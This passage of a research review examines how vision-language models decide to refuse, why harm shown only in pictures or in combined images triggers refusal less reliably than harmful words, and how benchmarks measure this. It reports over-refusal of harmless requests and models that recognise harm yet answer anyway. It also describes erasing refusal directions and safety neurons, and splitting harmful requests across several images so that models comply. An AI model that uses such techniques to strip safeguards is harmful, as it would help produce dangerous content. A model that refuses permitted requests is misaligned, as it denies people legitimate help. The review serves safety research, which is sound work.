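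When a model fails to keep pictures separate, it can attribute features of one to another. In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose a caption for one of two images. One model chose the right caption for a picture of yellow tulips shown alone, but chose "yellow tulips and red roses" when a picture of red roses was also present. Across 500 pairs, Qwen2.5-VL-3B could barely tell the right caption from the wrong and merged ones, and the problem persisted to some degree in Qwen3-VL-8B. Processing each image separately would prevent these errors, but the model could then not notice what the images have in common, so a latent inference from several pictures needs some of the same mixing that causes the errors.

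Researchers know more about binding, which is how models assign features to objects, within one image. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that models give each object an index based on its position, regardless of what the object is, and traced binding errors to failures of that indexing. *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026) traced errors in Qwen2.5-VL-7B to interference between objects that share a colour or a shape. According to *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the main signal for the order of objects comes from the vision encoder and a secondary one from the language model. If the encoder handles one picture at a time, the main signal can't show how an object in one photograph relates to an object in the next. The model would then have to rely on the secondary signal, but none of these three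 studies tested it across separate images.

### Finding the right picture and comparing two

The best-understood operation on several pictures is picking out the one a question refers to. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studied individual attention heads, the parallel units that make up a layer's attention, in four models. It measured which image each head attended to most when the question mentioned an object. The best head in each model attended most to the right image about 87% to 92% of the time, compared with 18% by chance. On a separate benchmark with ten images per question, a single head identified the right one 79% to 84% of the time, compared with 57% for dedicated image-search models such as CLIP.

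A head can attend to an image without passing on anything useful about it, so Park and colleagues trained a small retriever on each head's output to test whether that output identified the image. Only 35 to 47 heads were in both the top 100 by attention and the top 100 by output. Disabling heads on both lists lowered accuracy most consistently, while disabling heads on only one list had effects closer to those of disabling random heads. *Exploring Implicit Visual Misunderstandings in Multimodal Large Language Models through Attention Analysis* (2025) reports a related pattern. When images were shuffled, how often models attended to the right one hardly changed, while their accuracy varied much more.

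Comparing images is harder. In *Seen but Unsaid*, Zhang (2026) showed models a marked shape or point in one image and asked which of four labelled candidates in a second image matched it. In Qwen3-VL-8B, 32 attention heads did much of the comparison by letting the candidates' tokens attend to the first image. When Zhang spread those heads' attention evenly over the first image, keeping the total the same, accuracy fell by 17 points on abstract shapes and by 32 points on matching a point between two views of the same scene. Doing the same to control sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 4 points in those tests.

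With abstract shapes that were exact copies, the model chose the right one 41% of the time. A probe at the position where the model answers got 64%, so the activations held a better answer than the one the model gave. Removing the signal the probe used, or making it two or four times as strong, changed the model's accuracy by at most 0.2 points. The model had compared the shapes, but its output didn't depend on the result. With named shapes, the model could identify the marked shape and could find the letter of a named shape. Together, those skills should have given about 82% accuracy, but the model scored 63%, which looks much like the compositionality gap in text.

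The model failed at an earlier stage when matching the same part on two different objects of one kind. The image tokens contained information about the match, but little of it reached the answer position, and the 32 heads contributed almost nothing. Training only those heads' query and key weights, which determine where they attend, raised accuracy from 43% to 71%. But training the same number of random heads in the same layers raised it to 68%, so which heads were trained mattered much less than having some cross-image attention to train. This matters for refusal because, in the same model, a relation between two pictures may never reach the position where the reply begins, or may be readable there but have no effect.

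Video provides evidence about longer sequences. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) fine-tuned an image model on video, then blocked attention between frames in the first half of its layers. On questions the model had answered correctly before the block, accuracy fell by 18% to 61%, depending on the task, and some answers reversed, for example from a person standing up to a person sitting down. Normally, the frames exchange information in the early-to-middle layers, the question's tokens then collect it, and the last token receives it in the middle-to-late layers. The block had little effect on the same model before video training, so the model seems to have learned this exchange from examples that required it.

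These studies cover selecting an image, comparing marked regions and following events over time. None of them traces an unnamed concept that two photographs share, such as Argentina, from the pictures to a fact or rule that depends on it, and no other study appears to do so. In the glacier example, the model could recognise the country from each photograph separately and match the results when it reaches the question, without comparing the photographs directly. This wouldn't work when neither picture carries the meaning alone, and nobody has shown which layers or heads would combine the information in that case.

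Behavioural tests can't easily fill this gap either. *What do vision-language models see in the context?* (2025) found that most of the models it tested performed about as well when the pictures in their worked examples were blacked out, because they relied on the accompanying text. A model that answers correctly after seeing several pictures may therefore have made little use of some of them.

### Whether late recognition explains missed refusals

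Venhoff and colleagues measured only factual recall in LLaVA. Their result suggests that a model can recognise the content of a picture too late to use its stored facts. A model might also recognise harmful content too late to refuse, but showing that would require further evidence.

Suppose a model identifies what matters at layer $\ell_{\text{rec}}$, the refusal computation last takes in new information at $\ell_{\text{ref}}$, and the computation of the answer does so at $\ell_{\text{ans}}$. Late recognition produces a harmful answer in place of a refusal only if

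$$\ell_{\text{ref}} < \ell_{\text{rec}} \le \ell_{\text{ans}}$$

This simplifies a process that is spread over many layers, but it shows a problem with the timing explanation. In the LLaVA models, late recognition damaged the answer, so a model that identifies the glacier too late to recall Argentina gets the capital wrong instead of revealing it. For timing to cause a missed refusal, recognition must come too late to trigger refusal but early enough for recall. Whether that can happen depends on where the refusal layers lie. The explanation also predicts few missed refusals in models such as Gemma-3-12B, where recognition was early.

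The closest evidence comes from Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick (2026), in *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress*. They gave models a passage containing a false statement about a building, artwork or celebrity, then asked about the subject, either naming it or showing a picture of it. They kept only cases where the model could recognise the subject and knew the true fact. Asked which country a building was in, Gemma-3-12B answered from memory instead of from the passage 2% of the time when the prompt named the building and 83% of the time when it showed a picture. An operator's rule about Argentina is also text that should change how a model handles a topic, so a model could plausibly fail to apply the rule when a picture introduces the topic.

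Paraselli and colleagues trace the difference to the early MLPs that recall facts. With a name, attention from the name to the passage normally suppresses this recall. Blocking that attention made models answer from memory much more often, and restoring the MLPs' usual outputs largely undid the change. With a picture, blocking the attention had little effect, presumably because the model hadn't yet identified what the picture showed when the suppression would normally happen. Asking for written reasoning barely helped, whereas Venhoff and colleagues saw gains in recall.

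Yet Gemma-3-12B is one of the models in which Venhoff and colleagues found early recognition and no loss of recall. The model may take longer to identify a particular building than one of 50 common kinds of object, or slow recognition may be only part of the reason it ignores the passage. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no difference between names and pictures, but the larger Qwen and Ministral models still showed one. Suppressing a remembered fact is also a different task from refusing a request, and neither study measured refusals.

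To test this directly, researchers could give the same model some requests that name a prohibited subject and others that show it in a picture. They would confirm that the model recognises the picture, then make the recognised concept available in earlier layers. If the model then refused the picture requests as often as the named ones, late recognition would be a likely cause of the original difference. If it didn't, the model may recognise the subject in time but fail to connect it with refusal.

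## How refusal is triggered, and why words trigger it more readily than pictures

A model that has inferred Argentina from two photographs will still answer "Buenos Aires" unless that inference affects the part of its computation that produces refusals. Researchers have located that part mainly by studying requests that state the harm in words, because models refuse those reliably. More recently, researchers have tested how much of it responds to pictures.

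### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open text-only chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through each model and recorded the residual stream $h$ at every layer $\ell$. They took it at the positions $p$ of the template tokens, which follow the user's instruction and mark where the reply begins. Subtracting one average from the other gives a candidate direction:

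$$v_{\ell,p} = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmful}} h_{\ell,p}(x) \;-\; \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmless}} h_{\ell,p}(x)$$

Each model has one candidate for every combination of layer and position. The researchers tested them all on held-out instructions and kept the one that controlled refusal best while changing the model's other behaviour least.

Adding this direction to the activations made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. When the researchers erased the direction instead, models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions largely stopped refusing. In these models, then, refusal depended on the direction, and adding it was enough to cause refusal.

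The direction $v$ could encode a judgement that the request is harmful, a tendency to begin a refusal, or a mixture of the two. The subtraction can't distinguish these possibilities because the model refused the harmful instructions and answered the harmless ones. In the glacier example, the first possibility corresponds to representing that the request falls under the operator's rule, and the second to declining it.

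### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied harmful requests that Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B answered and harmless ones that they refused. At the last token of the user's instruction, harmful requests had similar activations whether or not the model refused them. At the last template token, just before the reply, activations grouped by whether the model refused, regardless of whether the request was harmful. In Llama 2, a direction computed at the instruction's last token had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the refusal direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 an unrelated one.

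Adding either direction could make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test that would distinguish the two. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests shifted the answers from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction generally left them at "No". This is what one would expect if the refusal direction mainly makes the wording of a refusal more likely.

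A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and answer it anyway. How often this happens seems to vary by model: a classifier based on the harmfulness signal flagged 94% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59% for Llama 3 and 55% for Qwen2. In those two models, many of the accepted requests apparently did not register as harmful.

Refusal directions also differ with the reason for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes separate directions for 11 categories, including hate speech, questions with missing information and tasks the model can't perform. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet steering along any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests by similar amounts, and the choice of direction mostly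 affected how the model worded its refusal. With the safety direction erased, the model still refused roughly 30% to 50% of the requests it declines for other reasons. *Minionese* (2026) summarises related work by Wollschläger and colleagues, who found families of directions that can each control refusal. A single direction is therefore convenient for controlling refusal but doesn't capture the whole mechanism.

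A vision-language model may also decline because the picture doesn't contain the answer. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions that their images could not answer. An instruction to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 percentage points, depending on the model and where the instruction was placed. A general instruction to refuse requests that should not be answered, which gave no reason, raised them by 18 to 41 points. A refusal is therefore weak evidence that the model detected that the image lacked the answer.

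A model can also decline a question while still using the picture. In *When Safety Overrides Vision* (Gupta and Chakraborty, 2026), models that had answered visual questions declined many of the same questions when told to be cautious. Corrupting the image still changed the score of the first word of their replies, so image information was reaching the output. The refusal direction clearly separated refusals from answers in Qwen3-VL-8B, less clearly in LLaVA-v1.6 and hardly at all in Phi-3-Vision, so such a direction may measure refusal well in one model but poorly in another.

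### A small set of neurons for harmful words

The most detailed comparison of words and pictures is *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, August 2026), which studied ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. It searched the language-model part of each one for safety neurons, whose activation helps cause a refusal. A neuron here is a single number that an attention or MLP part computes.

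The researchers used probes to select, from about a million neurons per model, those whose activations differed most between harmful requests the model refused and harmless ones it answered. They then replaced each leading candidate's activation with its average over harmless requests, and kept the neuron if this lowered the probability of a refusal's opening word significantly more than the same replacement did in 300 control neurons. Other neurons can take over when one stops contributing, so the researchers held the neurons they had found at their averages over harmless requests and repeated the search twice.

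This produced 48 to 130 text safety neurons per model, with an average of 88, or less than 0.01% of the total. Fixing them all at their average activations on harmless requests lowered refusal of directly harmful requests by 43 percentage points on average, but the effect varied widely. Refusal fell from 93% to 6% in Qwen3-VL-2B but only from 98% to 90% in Qwen3.5-9B, where the intervention mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" and the model still declined. The neurons accounted for more than half of such refusals in only four of the ten models, so the claim that about 88 neurons are responsible for most text-triggered refusal doesn't hold in general.

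The same search, run with harmful pictures and one neutral request, found between zero and nine neurons per model. Fixing these neurons had little consistent effect on refusals of pictures from other sources. However, fixing the neurons that respond to harmful words lowered refusal of harmful pictures by 20 points on average, so some refusals of pictures also depend on those neurons.

### Five directions against fifty

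Li and colleagues also looked for the directions at a single layer that best separate harmful from harmless inputs. They erased different numbers of these directions and counted the remaining refusals. They conclude that about five directions capture text safety, while at least 50 are needed for visual safety.

| Directions erased in Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text: change in refusal | Text: random directions | Pictures: change in refusal | Pictures: random directions |
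|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −5 points | −1 | −33 points | −11 |
| 50 | −6 points | −3 | −53 points | −25 |
| 100 | −7 points | −3 | −43 points | −16 |

For text, erasing more than five directions adds little, and the total effect is very small. Most text refusals remained, so the method may have missed most of what causes them. For pictures, erasing 50 directions lowered refusal by 20 points more than erasing five, but the same increase in random directions lowered it by 14 points. After subtracting the random effect, the reduction grows only from 22 points with five directions to 28 with 50.

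Three other models showed the same pattern before any such correction. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking fits the claim about text better, since five directions lowered its text refusals by 48 points and 50 directions lowered them by 52. It refused too few pictures for the researchers to measure the effect on picture refusals. Pictures also vary in more ways than short written requests, and Li and colleagues acknowledge they can't tell whether the extra directions are specific to safety. The evidence is therefore stronger for the shortage of visual safety neurons than for the ratio of five to 50.

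### Readable words inside a picture

Li and colleagues then measured ordinary refusals without intervening in the models. Starting from 472 harmful intentions, they paired different pictures with three kinds of request: one that states the harm, a neutral one about the activity shown, and a harmless question unrelated to the picture. Some pictures showed a harmful scene, and others contained only the harmful request as readable text.

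| Model | Harmful request, no picture | Neutral request, harmful scene | Neutral request, harmful words in picture | Harmless question, ordinary photo | Harmless question, harmful scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 62.1% | 78.8% | 18.4% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 89.2% | 95.1% | 17.7% | 25.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 57.8% | 89.2% | 7.3% | 5.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 89.1% | 99.5% | 19.2% | 17.4% |
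| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 10.4% | 61.7% | 2.2% | 3.5% |

With the neutral request, all ten models refused more often when the picture contained harmful words than when it showed a harmful scene. Both inputs reach the language model as image tokens, so the difference can't come from the input channel alone. Li and colleagues suggest that the model reads the words, which activates the same refusal mechanism as typed text.

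The comparison is tilted towards more refusal for words, though. The researchers kept only intentions that at least eight of the ten models had refused as plain text, which guarantees high refusal for wording of that kind. The readable text also states the whole request, whereas a scene may leave open what the user wants, so some of the gap could reflect missing information rather than a weaker response to pictures. The gap also varies a lot between models. Qwen3.5-9B refused 93% of the harmful scenes with the neutral request, while its version that reasons in writing refused 51%.

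Li and colleagues rightly count refusals in the last two columns as over-refusal, because answering a harmless question about a harmful picture isn't always a failure. In the glacier example, a user might send the photograph to ask which camera settings suit bright ice. The assistant could answer without breaking the operator's rule, because the request doesn't involve the forbidden topic in the picture. A low refusal rate in this condition is therefore poor evidence that the model missed the harm.

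A refusal in this test also doesn't show that the model detected the harm in the picture. In five of the ten models, the refusal rates for harmful scenes and ordinary photographs were within two percentage points of each other. The questions had nothing to do with the pictures, so models may have declined because the two didn't match, much as they do when an image lacks the evidence for an answer.

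### When the risk is only in the picture

A missed refusal requires a case where the picture changes what the request means. Xiao, Cui and colleagues (September 2026) studied such cases in *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*. They use "cross-modal safety drift" to mean the drop in safety when a picture gives a harmless-looking question a harmful meaning. In their pilot test, 98.3% of responses were safe when the words expressed the risk, compared with 53.3% when only the picture did. They count a suitable warning as safe, so these figures aren't refusal rates.

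To find out what went wrong, they read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B. Half came from harmless text with an unsafe picture, and half from text and pictures that were each harmless alone. In 37% of the replies, the model answered the written question as if the risky part of the picture weren't there. In the other 63%, it responded to the relevant content but missed what it implied for safety. In one of these, the model correctly identified a weapon that the question had described in neutral terms, but still gave the advice.

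The larger group suggests that recognition often isn't the obstacle. But the categories are based on replies, and a reply can omit something the model represents internally, so some of the 37% may belong in the larger group. Mentioning an object also doesn't show that the model worked out the harmful meaning of the object and the question together. A model that writes "this is a glacier in Patagonia" and then names the capital has recognised the landmark, but it may not have connected Argentina with the rule.

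### The refusal layers

Xiao and colleagues next located the refusal layers of Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma-3-12B. They computed a refusal direction $v_\ell$ at each layer by subtracting the average activation for harmless visual questions from the average for harmful text requests. They then added it to the activations at that layer while the model processed harmless questions. To measure the effect, they summed the probabilities of words that typically open a refusal and converted the total, $p_{\text{ref}}$, to log-odds:

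$$R = \log\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad \Delta_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{x \in \text{harmless}}\big[R(x;\, v_\ell) - R(x;\, 0)\big]$$

Here $R(x; v_\ell)$ is the score with the direction added and $R(x; 0)$ is the score without it. The refusal layers are those where $\Delta_\ell$ is particularly large. They lie mainly between layers 19 and 30 in Qwen3-VL-8B and between layers 20 and 48 in Gemma-3-12B.

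The method identifies where an added push towards refusal works best, which may not be where refusal is normally triggered. Gemma's range is also too wide to pinpoint a location. Still, the ranges are relevant to whether models fail to refuse because they recognise pictures too late. Venhoff and colleagues could identify common objects from Gemma-3-12B's early layers, well before layer 20. The model should therefore recognise such objects early enough to influence refusal. A meaning that it must infer from several inputs takes more hops and could emerge too late, but neither study measured when such meanings emerge.

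In another test, Xiao and colleagues paired each of 300 unsafe pictures with two versions of the same request, one with explicit harmful words and one without. At a middle refusal layer, the two versions had similar positions on an axis for general meaning but very different positions on the refusal axis. We would expect this result if the model understood both versions and only the explicit words triggered refusal. The evidence is limited because two inputs can match on one axis of meaning and differ on many others. The model may have understood the topic of both versions but not inferred the harmful purpose of the one without explicit words.

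The refusal layers do seem able to respond to picture-based requests. The researchers computed the difference between activations for text requests that the model refused and picture-based requests that it wrongly answered. Adding this difference to the activations for the picture-based requests made refusal more likely. At layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, just before the refusal layers, the addition affected risky inputs much more than harmless ones. The researchers' steering method, safety-awareness representation transfer, starts from this difference. It supplies a signal that the picture-based requests lacked, but not necessarily the one that a correct inference would have produced.

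### What the attention figures can support

Xiao and colleagues propose that visual risks fail to trigger refusal because they receive too little attention in the refusal layers. When the models refused a text request, harmful words received 16.23% of the attention on text tokens. When the models failed to refuse a request with an unsafe picture, image tokens with a harmful meaning received 2.98% of the attention on image tokens.

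These percentages have different denominators, so they don't show that words received over five times as much attention as visual risks. Comparing absolute amounts would require knowing how much attention went to text and to images overall. The number of tokens also affects the percentages. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a ten-token question would receive 10% of the text attention, while an object covering 8 of the 256 tokens that Gemma 3 uses for an image would receive about 3% of the image attention. A figure of 2.98% could therefore mean that the object received less than its share of attention or only that it was small.

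The comparison is also between successful refusals of text and failures to refuse pictures, so both the type of input and the outcome differ. Successful refusals of risky pictures would be a better control. If the risky image tokens received much more attention in those cases, the explanation would be more convincing.

### Why a text direction misreads pictures

In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (June 2026) tested whether refusal directions computed only from written instructions also work on pictures. They used the directions to steer models while the models described safe and unsafe pictures. At most layers, the steered models refused unsafe pictures more often than safe ones, so the directions carry over to some extent. But steering at some layers also made the models refuse many safe pictures, including 96.4% of them at layer 10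 of Gemma 3 4B.

The cause was a shift that safe and unsafe pictures shared. At the last position before the reply, image inputs lay far along the refusal direction whatever they showed. Let $h$ be the activation for a picture, $\hat d$ the refusal direction scaled to length 1, and $\mu$ the part of the activation that comes from having an image at all. The picture's position along the direction is then

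$$\langle h, \hat d\rangle = \langle \mu, \hat d\rangle + \langle h-\mu, \hat d\rangle$$

The term $\langle \mu, \hat d\rangle$ is the same for every picture, so it can't distinguish safe pictures from unsafe ones. The basic steering rule pushed each input in proportion to $\langle h, \hat d\rangle$, which includes this term, so a large shared term pushed safe pictures towards refusal too.

To estimate $\mu$, D'Incà and colleagues averaged the activations for randomly coloured images, which contain no objects or scenes. They subtracted this average from each picture's activation and steered only if the result still pointed towards refusal. With their complete method, re-centring reduced the share of safe pictures refused by Molmo2, another open vision-language model, from 99.2% to 7.3%. For InternVL3.5-8B, the share fell from 63.9% to 10.3%. Eight coloured images worked nearly as well as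 128 for estimating $\mu$.

Re-centring mainly provides a better threshold for deciding when to steer. It adds no information about which pictures are harmful, because subtracting the same vector from every activation moves the zero point along $\hat d$ but leaves the activations in the same order. The paper's separation score, which is the average cosine similarity for unsafe pictures minus the average for safe ones, does rise after re-centring. But cosine similarity also depends on the length of the activation, which the shared component can dominate.

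Without steering, the models refused at most 0.5% of the safe pictures. The shift alone therefore doesn't cause refusals, and a large projection onto a text-derived refusal direction doesn't by itself mean that the model is about to refuse. In the glacier example, a photograph from Chile could have a large projection just because it is a photograph.

An earlier paper, *Dynamic Token Reweighting for Robust Vision-Language Models* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), reports the opposite shift, in which adding a picture to a harmful request can move the activations away from refusal. (Jiang and colleagues subtract harmful from harmless when computing the direction, so its sign is reversed.) The two findings are compatible because Jiang and colleagues compare a picture with a written description of the same content, whereas D'Incà and colleagues measure from zero. A picture can be on the refusal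 side of zero and still be further from refusal than its description would be. The studies also used mostly different models, which may explain some of the contrast.

With the full method, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 78.5% of unsafe pictures, up from 14.2%, and only 2.2% of safe ones. Performance fell only slightly in most models, but Qwen3.5-9B's score on a general test of visual knowledge and reasoning dropped from 51% to 38%. The models only had to describe each picture, and D'Incà and colleagues count refusing to describe an unsafe one as a success, though a content moderator or a blind user might need that description. The method detects harmful content in a picture, but whether the model should refuse also depends on what the user wants to do with it.

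## What models do when harm appears only after inputs are combined

Whether a model should refuse can depend on a picture and a question together, so a fair test needs harmless combinations as well as harmful ones. Otherwise, a model that refuses everything would get a perfect score. A test based on the glacier example would include the forbidden question about the capital, a harmless question about the same photograph, and the question about the capital paired with a photograph from Chile.

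### One picture and one text

An early benchmark, *Safe Inputs but Unsafe Output* (2024), paired harmless photographs with harmless text to make requests that were unsafe in combination, in nine areas such as privacy and crime. On its 167 hand-written items, human judges rated 53% of GPT-4V's replies safe, and 13 of the 15 models scored below 50%. Larger models tended to do better. GPT-4o drafted another 102 items, which people then edited, and most of the models retested on these scored higher. Gemini 1.5's replies, for example, were safe on 75% of the drafted items and 52% of the hand-written ones. Many later benchmarks also use models to draft their items.

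A question can also reveal the harm by itself, which lets a model refuse without using the picture. To prevent this, *VLSBench* (2024) requires each question to be harmless without the safety-related information in the picture. *CSR-Bench* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) adds text-only versions of its items as controls, because a model that responds to only one input can appear to understand both.

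In *VLSU* (Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues, 2026), people rated the picture, the text and the combination separately as safe, borderline or unsafe for 8,187 photographs with accompanying text. Borderline content touches on a harmful subject without promoting harm, as a history question might. Models then had to label the combination. They were right about 90% of the time when all three ratings were unsafe. When only the combination was unsafe, the accuracy of five models ranged from about 20% to 55%. Guessing at random among the three labels would give 33%.

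Some of those errors come from misreading the picture or the text. But in 34% of all errors on the combined label, the model had labelled both correctly when it saw each alone. This is fairly direct evidence that the model failed to combine them, although the figure covers every kind of pair, and some of the errors may be slips such as calling a borderline pair safe.

Benchmarks that contain only unsafe pairs can be misleading. GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking correctly labelled 99.5% of the pairs in one such benchmark, MSTS, but only 40.8% of those in VLSU when borderline pairs were counted as safe. A model that called every pair unsafe would score 100% on MSTS and 33% on VLSU, so GLM's near-perfect MSTS score is weak evidence that it understood the pairs.

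Labelling a pair is also a different task from refusing a request, and Palaskar and colleagues tested refusal in only two models. When told to be harmless, Gemini 1.5 refused 91% of unsafe requests, but also 62% of borderline ones and 35% of safe ones. When told to be helpful, it refused 54%, 10% and 5%, respectively. The instruction changed how often the model refused without making it much better at telling the three kinds of request apart.

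### Seeing the parts without joining them

*Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm* (Saha, Suresh and colleagues, May 2026) presents MuPHI, a benchmark designed to find where models fail to combine the meaning of a picture with that of its caption. The researchers started from an earlier dataset of picture descriptions and captions that are harmless separately. They generated the pictures, printed the captions on them and had two annotators review each result. Of the 1,630 items, 659 are harmful (hate speech, physical harm, pornography or fraud) and 971 are harmless. The researchers made harmless counterparts by keeping the picture and changing the caption. They left out items that depend on obscure cultural references, so a model should be able to infer each harmful meaning from the captioned picture.

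Six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters labelled the items and explained their labels. GPT-5.4-mini compared their explanations of 96 items with explanations that people had checked, and scored several qualities from 0 to 3. For every model, at least 87.5% of explanations scored 2 or more for describing the picture, and at least 87.5% did for describing the caption. Only 52.1% to 76.0%, depending on the model, scored that well for identifying how the two produced the harm. For one fraud item, a model correctly described the object in the picture and identified the caption as a common idiom, but labelled the pair harmless because it never applied the idiom to the object.

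Saha and colleagues also checked whether a model's label changed when the caption did. They counted a flip as correct only if the model labelled both versions correctly:

$$\text{correct flip rate} = \frac{\text{pairs with both versions labelled correctly}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

This rate never exceeded 35% on 457 MuPHI pairs, or 25% on 1,050 pairs from an older collection of hateful memes, in which the caption stays the same and the picture changes. Both results are low, so the problem isn't confined to captions or to pictures.

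These models could evidently describe both parts well and still fail to work out what they mean together. Their errors on MuPHI were mostly harmless items labelled as harmful. When asked directly for a label, the open models caught 87.5% to 97.8% of the harmful items but recognised only 15% to 47.9% of the harmless ones. They must therefore have called both versions harmful in most of the pairs they failed. That is a failure to combine the inputs, but in an assistant it would more likely cause over-refusal than a missed refusal.

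The scores for explaining harm need the same caution. Half of the 96 items were harmless, and a model that invents a harm for one of them presumably loses points for explaining the mechanism too. The models described the parts better than they explained the combined effect, but part of that gap may reflect false alarms rather than missed harms.

Asking the models to describe the picture and the caption separately before judging them together raised the open models' average macro-F1 score by 17.5 points. (Macro-F1 averages performance on the harmful and harmless items.) Saha and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could read each part but needed help to connect them. They also note that the prompt didn't help GPT-5.5 because it had no excess of false alarms to correct, which suggests that much of the open models' gain came from fewer false alarms.

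GPT-5.5 is more relevant to missed refusals. It wrongly flagged only 5 of 48 harmless items, but it missed 13 of 48 harmful ones, and 17 when it had to describe the parts first. (If the 96 items form 48 pairs, it must have labelled both items correctly in at least 30 pairs before the description step was added, so the 35% ceiling on correct flips probably describes only the open models.) In one of the new misses, it identified the sexual meaning of the picture and caption together but called the item harmless because it defined harm too narrowly. A model would make a similar error if it inferred Argentina from the photographs but failed to see that the operator's rule covers it.

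Models may also be able to recognize MuPHI's harmless captions by tone alone, because a language model wrote most of them after the researchers asked it for positive phrases. This may partly explain why one classifier trained on MuPHI scored 90% there but averaged only 38% on three other collections of memes. *From Local Evidence to Safety Verdicts* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Wijewardena and colleagues, 2026) controls the wording more tightly. Its benchmark, SSU-Bench, has 117 pairs, of which 57 keep the picture and change one word or number in the question, and 60 keep the question and change part of the picture. In one pair, for example, the question is "Can I cross now?" and only the traffic light changes. Such small changes make it much harder to find the right answer from tone or style.

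### Harm spread over several pictures

MIR-SafetyBench tests requests whose harmful meaning depends on how two to four pictures relate to each other. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Side Effects of Being Smart*, began with 600 harmful written questions in six categories, including violence, privacy and illegal activities. They turned these into 2,676 multi-image items, using nine relations in four groups:

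- Temporal items show stages of an event. A harmless one might show a glacier in 1970 and today, and ask what happened in between.
- Spatial items connect different places, or put an object in a setting that changes how it looks.
- Semantic items use similar objects, or parts of one larger picture.
- Logical items require an analogy, a cause, or an answer put together from several smaller questions.

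The harmful-response rate, which the paper calls the attack success rate, is the share of unsafe items that a model answers harmfully. A separate classifier labeled each reply as harmful or not. Across 19 models, the rate ranged from 15.25% for GPT-5.1 to 87.63% for GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking. It was above 50% for all models except GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, and LLaVA-1.5-7B, which was one of the weakest models in the test.

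A harmful answer suggests that the model had enough information to work out the request's purpose. It doesn't show that the model inferred that purpose by relating the pictures. Each picture also carried a written keyword, so a model might combine the keywords with the question and make little use of the scenes. The test therefore measures how models respond to harm spread across several pictures and words, but it can't isolate visual inference.

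Chen and colleagues manually reviewed harmful replies and report that models most often seemed to solve the puzzle without applying any safety constraint. In some replies, however, the model mentioned the risk and gave the harmful procedure anyway.

GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking may be an extreme example. When Palaskar and colleagues asked it to label MSTS pairs, it labelled nearly all of them unsafe. When asked to answer requests from MIR-SafetyBench, it complied with nearly nine in ten. The two benchmarks contain different items, so this comparison can't prove that the model detected the harm in the requests it answered. But the results fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that text models can represent a request as harmful and still not refuse it.

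### What counts as a safe answer

LLaVA-1.5-7B's low rate shows why it matters how a model avoids a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues had another language model, DeepSeek-R1, sort the safe replies into four types. In the glacier example, an assistant could:

- decline because the question concerns Argentina, which would be a correct refusal;
- talk about penguins, having misunderstood the question;
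- say only that it can't help, which would be an unexplained refusal;
- explain in general terms how countries choose their capitals, which would be an evasion.

All four keep "Buenos Aires" out of the reply, but only the correct refusal shows that the assistant connected the photographs with the rule.

| Model | Harmful replies | Correct refusals (share of safe replies) | Misunderstandings | Unexplained refusals | Evasions |
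|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 46.5% | 1.8% | 46.5% | 2.0% | 49.7% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 87.6% | 0.9% | 8.5% | 0.3% | 90.3% |
| InternVL3-78B | 74.3% | 10.3% | 6.4% | 33.8% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 58.6% | 2.7% | 2.9% | 62.5% | 31.9% |
| GPT-4o | 69.6% | 13.3% | 5.0% | 30.0% | 51.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.2% | 74.0% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39.2% | 71.9% | 3.3% | 2.8% | 22.0% |
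| GPT-5.1 | 15.3% | 87.1% | 0.6% | 2.7% | 9.6% |

The last four columns break down only the safe replies, so comparing models also requires the harmful-response rate. Correct refusals made up about 74% of all replies from GPT-5.1, 44% from Gemini 3 Pro, 4% from GPT-4o and 1% from LLaVA-1.5-7B. By that measure, LLaVA was far less safe than Gemini 3 Pro, although their harmful-response rates differed by only seven points.

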